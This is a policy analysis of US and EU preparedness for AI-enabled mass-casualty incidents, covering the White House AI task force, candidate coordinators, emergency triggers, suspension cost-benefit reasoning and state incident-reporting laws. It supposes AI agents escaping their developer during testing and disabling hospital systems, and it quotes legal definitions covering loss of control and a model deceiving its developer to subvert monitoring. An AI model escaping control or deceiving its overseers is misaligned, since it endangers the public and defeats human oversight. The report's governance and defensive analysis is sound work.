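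Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter and the other members, who include Vance, Wiles, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. These members give the Force better access to the president than any ordinary agency has, but its access to people who run disaster responses is less obvious. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA was absent from the Force.

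Trump's announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, gave the Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI, which is a policy role. The Force's charter comes closer to emergency response. It directs the Force to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authorities. The charter leaves risk management mainly to the industry. The Force's work can continue beyond 120 days, or an agency can take over its functions.

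At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted the charter and divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees: Michael's on reporting and response, Kupor's on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross lead a separate group on carrying out the accord. The Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, covering cyber-attacks, biosecurity and control of models.

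Michael's committee comes closest to having an emergency role. Its task is to devise ways for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force's leaders also warned the developers that they would not tolerate late notification (quoted in Stan's 2026 report of the meeting, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But if the developer in the agent case called Michael's office at two in the morning to report that its agents had escaped, whoever answered would have no publicly known instructions on which agency to call next, and no publicly known authority to decide anything.

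The Force's report is due in February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it 1 February. The report could recommend a coordinator, but the charter limits any such recommendation to powers that agencies already have.

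In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, objects that the guidance is for the organisations that train and test agents, not the outsiders whom the agents attack. Mitiga sells help to such outsiders, but the objection is fair. In the agent case, unlike the developer, the hospitals would have no federal guide written for their situation.

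On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force. It coordinates AI investigations across the department, includes the FBI, and is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's Force, according to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bracewell, 2026). It could spare developers from dealing with several prosecutors' offices at once. Members of Clayton's Force met again a week later. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. These measures would improve what the government knows in the first hours of an incident, but they don't settle who acts on that information.

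### Would the existing plans be enough?

The lack of a coordinator may not matter if the existing hazard plans can cope with an AI-enabled incident. The case for relying on them goes like this:

1. What responders have to do depends on the consequences of an event, not on its cause. A patient with an engineered infection needs the same isolation ward whether the attacker learned biology from a chatbot or from a textbook.
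2. AI hurts people by familiar means, such as disease, contamination and failing machines.
3. The government already has plans, lead agencies and trained people for those kinds of harm.
4. Every additional coordinator takes time to brief and gives agencies something else to argue about.

If all this is right, the government should use its existing plans and leave the AI's role to investigators, as one more fact about how the attacker carried out the attack.

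Much of this argument is right. The claim that AI hurts people by familiar means fits all three hypothetical cases, since each fills hospitals with patients whom doctors know how to treat. The federal lead on COVID-19 changed twice in three weeks in 2020, which supports the worry about additional coordinators. In the radiological case, the conclusion holds almost completely, because responders need only the suspect's conversations from the developer, and the FBI can ask for those just as it asks a telephone company for call records.

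The weak point is the claim that the response depends only on consequences. This holds for treating the injured but not for stopping the source. In the agent case, the agents are still disabling hospital systems while ambulances are on the road, so the number of further casualties depends on what someone does about the software in the meantime.

Defenders of the existing plans can reasonably reply that emergency plans have always dealt with sources that are still active, such as infected people who keep infecting others, damaged reactors that keep leaking, and attackers who remain at large. If an active source were enough to require a special coordinator, every epidemic would need one.

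When an AI model runs on a developer's servers, often only the developer can see who else asked the same questions or how many agents the model started, and only the developer can switch it off quickly. By contrast, epidemiologists can test patients themselves, and radiation teams bring their own instruments. The existing plans give an AI developer no defined duties like those of a reactor's owner, so each agency would have to arrange its own access. The FBI, HHS and CISA might all call the same company on the same night with different requests.

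Shutting down a model can also do harm, because businesses, hospitals and perhaps the armed forces may depend on it. HHS can estimate how many patients an outage would endanger, and the FBI can judge the risk of a second attack, but somebody has to weigh those risks against each other within an hour or two. None of the hazard plans assigns that decision, which is different in kind from deciding where to send ambulances.

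This reply doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer is no better placed than anyone else to see or stop the copies. The government would have to fall back on treating the consequences and catching the attacker, which the existing plans already cover. Where the reply does work, it shows a need for one official who speaks to the developer for the whole government and takes the question of a shutdown to someone with the power to decide it. That job is fairly narrow and would fit inside the existing plans, so the reply doesn't show that the country needs a separate AI emergency plan with its own lead agencies and command posts.

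### Candidates for the job

No existing office meets all the requirements for the job. The coordinator would have to understand the developer's engineers, be reachable at night, and be able to get the FBI director, the health secretary and the president on the phone. The job also has to cover both outbreaks and cyberattacks.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed CAISI, the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, as the coordinator. CAISI knows the subject best. It has voluntary agreements with the developers and a mandate to evaluate dangerous capabilities in cyber and biology, so its staff could judge whether the chatbot's answers in the outbreak case were any use to an attacker. Horizon reports that CAISI has also tested foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. Developers seem comfortable with CAISI, and OpenAI has publicly argued for giving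 it a larger role in testing.

But CAISI sits inside NIST, a standards and measurement agency. It has little standing to convene the FBI and FEMA, and its position within the government is uncertain. Under the June order, NIST is only consulted on the benchmark and the voluntary framework, and Horizon noted reports that some testing work might move to the NSA. CAISI would make an excellent technical adviser to a coordinator, but as the coordinator it would spend the first hours of an incident persuading larger agencies to work with it.

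The Department of Homeland Security has the best existing claim to the role of AI coordinator. Its secretary would already be coordinating the federal response in all three cases, and through FEMA and CISA it can bring relief to patients and technical help to hospitals without asking another department. Choosing it would also require the fewest new arrangements, which should appeal to anyone persuaded by the case for the existing plans.

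However, the department has been losing capacity. According to Horizon, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June 2026, and FEMA may be about to shrink. Because CISA is not part of the Super Intelligence Force, the department also may not know the officials who have been dealing with the developers. Some of this could change. In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, a Democratic congressional aide predicts that her party, which takes control of the House in January, will try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up the hiring of cyber specialists.

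For the agent case alone, the National Cyber Director is probably the strongest candidate. Cairncross works close to the president, already has a legal duty to plan for major cyber-attacks, and meets the developers through the accord's working group. Horizon says his office reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order. But the office is small, with a few dozen staff, and had recently lost some of its AI specialists.

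The larger objection is that his legal role is limited to cyber matters, so it would not cover an outbreak. There is no reason to assume that the first AI-enabled mass-casualty incident will involve hacking. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects AI to have its own "Mythos moment" in biology soon, although Horizon adds that many are sceptical. If he is right, officials who chose a coordinator with Mythos in mind would have prepared for another cyber threat rather than a biological one.

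Clayton is the most likely choice in practice, because he already has the Force, the president's attention and a working relationship with the developers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he also helped start a cybersecurity practice at his law firm, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and handled terrorism cases as the US attorney in Manhattan. As intelligence director, he can quickly find out whether a foreign government was involved in an attack, which would be one of the president's first questions in any of the three cases.

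Still, the director of national intelligence coordinates spy agencies, and managing a domestic emergency would be an odd addition to that job. In the outbreak case, the coordinator would ask an American company about its users' private conversations. Many people would object if the head of the intelligence services made that request, and the company's lawyers might well resist it. OpenAI and others have already argued that a civilian agency, not the NSA, should evaluate models. Intelligence officials are also used to keeping information secret, while state health departments need it the same day. And Clayton's AI role depends on a task force that may close in February.

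The remaining option is a new White House office that deals only with AI emergencies. It would be modeled on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in December 2022 to advise the president on biological threats and coordinate federal work on them. An AI version could cover both biological and cyber incidents, with a director who has no other job and staff who know the developers before an incident occurs. The AI emergency response unit that Wasil and colleagues proposed could sit inside it. Congress could also write the office into law so that it wouldn't expire the way a task force does when its term ends.

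The history of the White House pandemic office is the best argument against expecting much from a White House coordinator for AI. After the Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration set up a global health security directorate on the National Security Council staff. The first Trump administration folded it into other directorates in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19. Congress responded by creating an office by statute, which the Biden administration opened in 2023. By mid-2025, press reports described the office as having almost no staff, and Gerald Parker, the biosecurity official whom the White House had chosen to head it, resigned that July. Horizon's 2026 survey of the White House offices involved in AI security doesn't mention the office, though it is mostly about cyber.

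Congress could protect an AI office somewhat better, for example by requiring Senate confirmation of its director and regular reports on its staffing, but the office would still depend on a president who wanted to use it. A president who wants a coordinator needn't wait for Congress. A short directive could name one of the existing candidates, give that person CAISI's experts as advisers, and tell the departments to respond when the coordinator calls.

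## When an event becomes an AI emergency

A coordinator can't start work until somebody decides that there is an emergency. In the agent case, the developer might learn at midnight that its agents have escaped, while officials in Washington treat three hospital failures as unrelated faults until the next afternoon. A trigger is a finding or event that starts an emergency procedure. If the government and the developers agree on triggers in advance, the duty officer who takes the developer's call only has to check whether one has occurred, which is much easier than working out whether the country has a crisis.

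### Four kinds of trigger

Some warnings come from testing, when a developer or CAISI finds that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into hospital networks, before anyone has used it that way. Officials usually have days or weeks to respond, for example by asking the developer to delay a release. The announcement of Mythos was a warning of this kind.

A developer may also notice a suspicious user, such as someone who keeps asking about poisons and crowded buildings. Often nobody else knows about the conversations, and the developer can't tell whether the user is planning an attack or researching a novel. OpenAI was in roughly this position eight months before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. The developer may need to call the police in such a case, but the White House would rarely need to be involved.

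An incident under way is more urgent. In the agent case, the software is already disabling hospital systems, and the harm grows by the hour. The danger is clear, even though nobody knows how far it will spread.

In the outbreak and radiological cases, confirmed casualties or contamination trigger the disease and radiation plans immediately, whether or not there is evidence that the attacker used AI. The remaining question is whether to start an emergency procedure with the AI developer as well.

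Evidence of harm is weakest in testing and strongest once there are casualties, whereas evidence of AI's role tends to be strongest in testing. A tester has seen the model behave dangerously but can only guess whether it will ever hurt anyone, while a doctor in the outbreak case can count the patients but does not know whether a chatbot contributed. Officials who waited to be sure of both harm and AI's role would nearly always act too late, so each kind of trigger needs its own standard of evidence.

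### The cyber severity scale

The United States already ranks cyber incidents on a scale from 0 to 5. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* define the levels mainly by how officials expect an incident to affect public health and safety, national security, the economy and civil liberties. CISA's draft response plan attaches consequences to some of these levels.

| Level | Name and colour | Expected effect | Consequence under the draft plan |
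|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline (white or blue) | None worth noting, or very unlikely | None |
| 1 | Low (green) | Unlikely | None |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Possible | The plan starts to apply |
| 3 | High (orange) | A demonstrable effect is likely | The incident is "significant", and agencies may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group |
| 4 | Severe (red) | A significant effect is likely | As for level 3 |
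| 5 | Emergency (black) | An imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the stability of the government or American lives | As for level 3 |

The lower levels differ mostly in how likely the harm is, and levels 3 and 4 differ in how bad it would be. An incident can therefore move up the scale because someone has learned more about it, even if it has not gotten worse.

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that endangers computers, their data or the infrastructure they control. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so an event caused by escaped AI agents qualifies. If the agents disable one hospital's systems, its technicians may suspect a bad software update, and an analyst would probably rate the event at severity level 1 or 2. Three such hospitals in three states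 look like three level 2 events until somebody connects them, which the agents' developer could do with one telephone call. The directive counts related incidents together, so once connected they become a single incident at level 3 or 4, even though nothing has changed in the hospitals.

Read literally, though, the level 5 definition might apply to the agent case from the first diverted ambulance, because it covers threats to American lives without setting a minimum number. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, criticised Obama's directive for providing no standard method of ranking incidents on the scale. CISA does have a scoring system, which combines eight attributes of an incident, and CISA promises federal agencies a rating within an hour of their report. But one of the attributes is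 the type of actor responsible, and an analyst may not know what to enter when no person or group sent the agent.

Officials can start working together before they agree on a number. The directive requires a coordination group to form if two of the agencies that normally take part in White House cyber meetings ask for one. A group must also form when a significant incident hits infrastructure that the secretary of homeland security has listed as capable of causing a regional or national catastrophe. In the agent case, a joint request from the FBI and CISA would be enough, and they could make it on the first night.

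They should be careful with the numbers, however. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* list the cyber levels beside the disaster levels, which run in the opposite direction. A level 1 disaster overwhelms every tier of government, while a level 1 cyber incident is unlikely to affect anyone beyond its immediate victims. If a CISA official told FEMA that the hospitals were "at level four", FEMA could easily misjudge how serious the incident was.

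The outbreak and radiological cases probably don't belong on the scale. In both, the chatbot ran normally and no computer was in danger. The directive includes exploitable vulnerabilities, but counting a weakness in the chatbot's safeguards as one would stretch the definition of a cyber incident a long way. It would also bring in experts on network defence when officials needed experts on pathogens. The draft plan covers only the cyber part of an incident and leaves physical consequences to other plans. So the country's one ready-made scale for digital emergencies works reasonably well for runaway software but not for a chatbot that helped to start an epidemic.

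### An alarm tied to the developer's own claims

A trigger designed for AI would have to cover both. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contains the most developed proposal. It would be a legal regime for only the most extreme threats, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and it has three phases.

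In the preparatory phase, before release, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model won't pose an unacceptable threat to national security once it is public. The case breaks broad claims into narrower ones. For example, the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat is broken into claims such as that it can't help a technical user without security training to find and exploit software flaws. The developer supports each narrow claim with evidence, such as a trial in which novices do no better with the model than without it. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case.

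In the rapid response phase, the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer and the agency would each have named contacts and a phone line or mailbox monitored day and night. The notice would briefly describe what led up to the incident, its effects, and what the developer has done about it. The agency would then coordinate any containment needed.

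Hardening defenses, as Ortega calls it, begins after the danger has passed. The agency could investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the model. It could also order changes at every developer with the same weakness, not only the one that reported it.

Ortega describes a hypothetical case in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity grid employees. The developer had conceded that the model could help with a cyber-attack but claimed its safeguards would prevent this, so the discovery weakens that claim. The developer reports it after six hours. The agency warns the grid's operators, checks that the attack hasn't happened yet, and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, it starts to investigate the cause, and eventually requires all developers to test for the same failure.

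The main advantage of this definition is that people can do the difficult analysis before an emergency. Ortega contrasts it with the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An engineer on the night shift who discovers an attack on a water plant may know too little about water plants to apply the OECD's test, but can more easily check the event against a list of claims that colleagues wrote months earlier. The definition also covers near misses, as nuclear regulation does. In 2024 a nuclear operator in Connecticut had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of order for eight hours, although the reactor was in no danger of melting down.

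The definition has trouble with all three hypothetical cases, in different ways.

In the outbreak case, whether the developer must report depends on what "weakens" means, and Ortega doesn't specify the standard of evidence. Suppose the developer had claimed that its chatbot couldn't help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. On a loose reading, the suspect's months of biology questions make that claim a little less likely, so the developer must report within a day. On a strict reading, the claim isn't weakened until biologists show that the answers were useful, which could take weeks. Only the loose reading helps in an emergency, but it would also require reports about any biology student arrested for something unrelated. And the developer would probably learn about the suspect from the FBI, so it would be reporting information the government already had.

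The radiological case may not count as an incident, because the definition depends on whether the developer was wrong about its model, and here the developer may have been right. If the suspect used the chatbot only to choose a street and rent a van, the conversations don't weaken any of the developer's claims about radioactive material. They may still identify a second target, which would make them urgent evidence.

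The agents' escape would severely undermine any claim that the developer can control its agents. But they escaped during a test, and Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, so the developer might not have filed a case yet. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write one for internal use too. Extending the rule to internal use seems clearly worthwhile, since otherwise it would miss the most obvious emergency of the three.

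Two other gaps are harder to close. Ortega leaves open how the regime would apply to open-weight models. The rule also gives developers an incentive to claim as little as possible, because a claim they never made can't weaken. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but broad claims bring back some of the vagueness the proposal was meant to remove.

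Ortega uses the definition to trigger a telephone call, not a national emergency, and much of this criticism would be unfair if it assumed otherwise. The agency that answers the call decides whether anything needs containing. A low threshold is right for a call that takes little effort, but the agency still needs a way to identify the few calls that require a further response.

### A billion users and ten plotters

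The difficulty of picking them out is clearest with suspicious users. In an example with invented figures, a chatbot has one billion users, ten of whom are planning mass murder. A remarkably accurate automated monitor catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else.

The monitor will catch all ten plotters, or nine with bad luck. It will also flag about 100,000 innocent users, 0.01% of roughly a billion. A flagged person therefore has about a one in 10,000 chance of being a plotter. Spending ten minutes on each flagged person would take one reviewer more than eight years of full-time work. For half of those flagged to be plotters, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 100 million innocent users.

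So a flag from a monitor can't be the trigger for an emergency. Monitoring can still be useful, because a real developer could draw on several things that the example leaves out.

Reviewers can check the flags in stages. If a second check cleared 99.9% of the innocent people and kept nine of the ten plotters, the list would shrink to about 109 names, about one in twelve of them a plotter. Police could work through a list that short. But these figures are optimistic, because innocent conversations that the monitor flagged, such as those of crime novelists and toxicology students, are more likely than most to be flagged again at each later stage.

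The example also treats all users alike, but an incident can narrow the search. In the outbreak case, suppose ten million of the users live in the two affected states and police suspect one accomplice there. The same monitor would flag about 1,000 innocent people in those states, and about twenty reviewers could read their conversations in a day. Weak signals from the week before the outbreak may therefore deserve urgent review once it has happened.

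The example is too optimistic because it leaves out two more problems. Nobody knows how many plotters there are, so no developer can establish that its monitor catches 99% of them. Plotters can also open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or use an open-weight model on a home computer, where the monitor doesn't operate.

### When suspending a model is worth the cost

Once a warning looks serious, somebody has to decide whether to suspend the model. The simplest rule compares expected losses. If suspension causes a loss of C and has probability p of averting a loss of L, it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ L.

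Suppose, again with invented figures, that suspending the model for a day costs users and the developer $100 million, and that a second attack would cost $50 billion. Suspension is then justified if it has more than a 0.2% chance, or one in 500, of preventing that attack. Officials should therefore suspend the model even if they are almost sure that it will make no difference, which is how we treat a bomb threat at an airport.

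The variable p is the probability that another attack is coming and that suspending this model would stop it. It is easy to confuse with the probability of another attack alone. In the radiological case, investigators might be fairly sure of a second device, but the suspect is dead and an accomplice with a finished device doesn't need a chatbot, so suspension would avert almost nothing. In the outbreak case, officials might put the chance of another attacker who still needs the model at 5%, and the chance that a suspension would stop that person at 10%. That makes p 0.5%, which is above the threshold. If the attacker could simply switch to an open-weight model, the second figure might fall to 1%, and p would drop to 0.05%, well below the threshold.

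The rule also compares suspension only with doing nothing, so suspension can pass the test even when a narrower measure would be better. Suppose the developer could instead block detailed answers about biology for a day, at a cost of $2 million, and get four-fifths of the protection. Suspending the whole model would still pass, but it would add only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of averting the attack. That extra protection is worth $50 million and would cost another $98 million.

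Suspending a model may cause deaths as well as financial losses if hospitals depend on it. The developer bears much of the loss from a suspension but only a small part of the loss from an attack. A developer that follows its own interest will therefore wait for stronger evidence before suspending the model than the public would want.

Finally, governments have to be willing to keep following a rule after false alarms. With a threshold of one in 500, officials acting on borderline cases would suspend models needlessly an average of 499 times for every disaster they averted. The expected benefit would equal the expected harm from the suspensions, but I doubt that any government would continue after the fifth false alarm. A realistic threshold has to be higher, or the measures have to be much less disruptive than a full suspension.

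### What the anthrax letters show about proof

All these decisions come before anyone knows what part AI played. The anthrax attacks of 2001 show how long proof can take. Someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill.

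The response to the 2001 anthrax letters took weeks. Doctors in Florida found signs of anthrax in the first known patient on 3 October, and officials announced the diagnosis the next day. A Senate office opened one of the letters on 15 October. The Postal Service closed two contaminated sorting centres, in New Jersey on 18 October and in Washington on 21 October. Antibiotics were given to 10,000 people who might have breathed in spores. Investigators didn't yet know whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or one person acting alone was responsible.

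The answer took years. Scientists had to develop and validate new genetic tests before the investigators could trace the spores, in 2007, to a single flask at an army laboratory. Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept the flask, killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. The department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone. A year later a committee of scientists disagreed about the strength of part of the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that the science by itself couldn't settle where the spores came from. The committee did find it consistent with the FBI's conclusion, the Associated Press (2011) reported, but "not as definitive as stated". (The department's case also relied on ordinary detective work, such as records of Ivins's late nights in the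 laboratory.)

Doctors and postal managers could act so much sooner because they only needed to know that the disease was anthrax and that it travelled by post, not who had sent it. The delay that mattered to the victims was in tracing the route, which took days. The Washington sorting centre closed six days after the Senate letter was discovered, the day one of its workers died. Another died the next day. Closing the centre earlier might not have saved either man, but identifying the sender would not have helped them.

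Proving AI's role could take even longer. Investigators can learn fairly quickly from a laptop or a developer's records that an attacker used a chatbot, but no genetic test can show whether the attacker needed it. At Tumbler Ridge, that question was still unresolved months later.

Assigning blame too early also does damage. By August 2002 it was widely known that the anthrax investigators were interested in another scientist, Steven Hatfill. They eventually excluded him because genetic work traced the anthrax to a flask that Ivins kept in rooms Hatfill had never had access to. An official who announces on the second day that a particular model caused an epidemic could make the same kind of mistake, and could also send responders to the wrong company while the company whose model was involved stays silent.

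### Deciding before the proof arrives

The emergency procedure should therefore begin when there is reasonable suspicion that an event has killed or injured many people, or could soon do so, and that a developer has something responders need now, either evidence or the ability to stop the harm. The trigger should not depend on whether AI contributed materially. All three hypothetical cases meet both conditions on the first day. The suspicious user who might be a novelist does not meet both, and neither does an alarming test result for a model that nobody outside the company can access.

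Meeting the trigger should start contact with the developer and bring in the coordinator. No other measure should follow automatically, because the measures differ so much in the harm they do if the suspicion is wrong. Asking a developer to preserve its records does almost no harm, and a lost record may be impossible to recover. The developer can also close the suspect's accounts and look for other users who received the same answers, although searching private conversations needs a stronger reason than preserving them. Restricting a function for everybody should require some sign that the source of harm is still active and that the restriction would affect it. A full suspension should require the same evidence and an estimate of who would be harmed by it.

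Speed can justify a drastic measure if it is easy to reverse. On 11 September 2001, as Ortega notes, the Federal Aviation Administration had shut down American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. It didn't know who the hijackers were or how many more there might be. The shutdown stranded a great many people, but officials could lift it once they knew more. A suspended model can also come back the next morning, and officials should have to renew the suspension every day or let it lapse. (Whether they have the legal power to order one, and when they may declare an emergency, are separate questions.)

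Other decisions can wait for the investigators. Nobody needs to settle in the first week whether the developer was negligent, whether Congress should ban a type of model, or whether the chatbot "caused" the deaths. The question of whether a foreign government was involved is harder to leave open, because the president will face pressure to retaliate long before the evidence is good. The anthrax investigators considered a state sponsor for years before the investigation led them to an American army laboratory.

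## What developers must report, and how soon

An agreed trigger does nothing if only the developer's staff know it has occurred. In the agent case, the company's engineers could spend the whole first night trying to track down their agents without telling anyone outside the company. Three American states and the European Union legally require developers to report serious incidents. But most of these duties begin only after someone has died or been injured, and the events of 2026 suggest that a developer can be slow to realise that its software is responsible.

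### Duties, disclosures and requests for help

A reporting duty legally requires a developer to tell an authority about an incident within a set time. In a voluntary disclosure, a company chooses whether to tell the public, a victim or the government, as well as when and in how much detail. Someone who requests help wants the recipient to do something, such as cancel a stolen password or send investigators.

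One phone call can both meet a legal duty to report and get the developer help, but often it doesn't do both. An engineer who asks a friend at CISA for advice has probably not met any legal duty to report. A state office that receives a report may file it without noticing that the sender needs urgent help.

### The rules in three states and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, taking effect in January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027, so only California's apply in December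 2026.

All three states' laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that figure now, but analysts expect about 30 to by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, wherever the developer is based.

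In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was drafted by experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's reporting duty applies even to developers who don't sign.

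| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incident", including a single death |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
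| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
| What the recipient may do | Pass it to the governor, legislature, state agencies or federal government | Pass it to other government bodies | Pass it to the governor, legislature, state agencies or federal government | Ask for more information and use the Act's enforcement powers |
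| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines under the AI Act |

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose that in the outbreak case the FBI calls the developer on the first day, and biologists take three weeks to conclude that the chatbot's answers were useful. The developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only then, in which case California would get its report about five weeks after the call. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which could be within days of the FBI's call.

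### What counts as reportable

The three states share a definition of a critical safety incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeat California's wording almost exactly. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
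2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyber-attack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.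 The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

The radiological case probably falls outside these reporting rules, because the chatbot helped only with logistics and gave no expert-level help with a weapon. No state would require the developer to hand over the suspect's conversations unprompted, so the FBI would have to ask for them.

In the outbreak case, the developer would have to judge whether its chatbot's answers were expert-level, whether they contributed materially, and whether similar information was available elsewhere, such as in a library book. Investigators could take months to answer these questions. It is also unclear whether the developer must wait until there are more than 50 victims before reporting. The text refers to harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which may allow for an earlier report, but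 a cautious lawyer could read it either way.

The worst problem arises in the agent case, because loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and for some days nobody can tell whether anyone died because ambulances were diverted. The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", so the event must first meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Read literally, these rules might not require a developer whose agents are switching off hospital computers to call anyone until a patient has been harmed.

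The fourth kind of event might cover the agent case if the agents deceived the developer to escape. The California Legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally, and a responsible company would alert someone regardless. But the rule is meant for companies that wouldn't, and anyone reading it during an incident should be able to tell immediately whether they must report.

Europe's code sets a lower threshold for harm and allows more time. One death is enough to require a report, and the model's role need only be reasonably suspected. The developer then has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. In the agent case, the five-day limit would probably apply, because a hospital that restores its systems from backups by the weekend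 hasn't suffered an irreversible disruption. Five days is reasonable for a regulator investigating what went wrong, but far too slow for anyone running an emergency.

### What the report contains and where it goes

The ordinary state report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. In New York and Illinois, at least, a developer should be able to write it in an hour. Developers are not asked whether the model is still causing harm, whether other users received the same answers, or whom to call back.

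European reports contain much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), they cover the chain of events, the people affected, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause. Developers send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the three states, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to.

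For the most urgent incidents, the state laws let the developer report to any authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". This flexibility is useful when the hazard could be a virus or a computer worm. But in the agent case, one developer might call the FBI, another the local police, and a third the governor's office. All three would be complying with the law, but their reports might not reach whoever is coordinating the response. California's emergency office may forward a report to the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and it has no deadline for deciding.

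The penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and are small for companies of that size. A first fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but the penalty sections set no fine for them if they don't. In practice, these laws rely mostly on companies' fear of public criticism if they fail to report.

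### The gap in federal law

No federal law requires a developer to report an AI incident as such. The closest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which will require organisations in critical sectors to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties don't apply until CISA finishes the rule defining which organisations and incidents they cover. CISA published a proposal in 2024 but had not finished the rule as of December 2026.

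Even a finished rule would fit the agent case badly, because the duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. The hospitals would have up to 72 hours to report, while the developer would have no duty to report, even though it could immediately link their failures.

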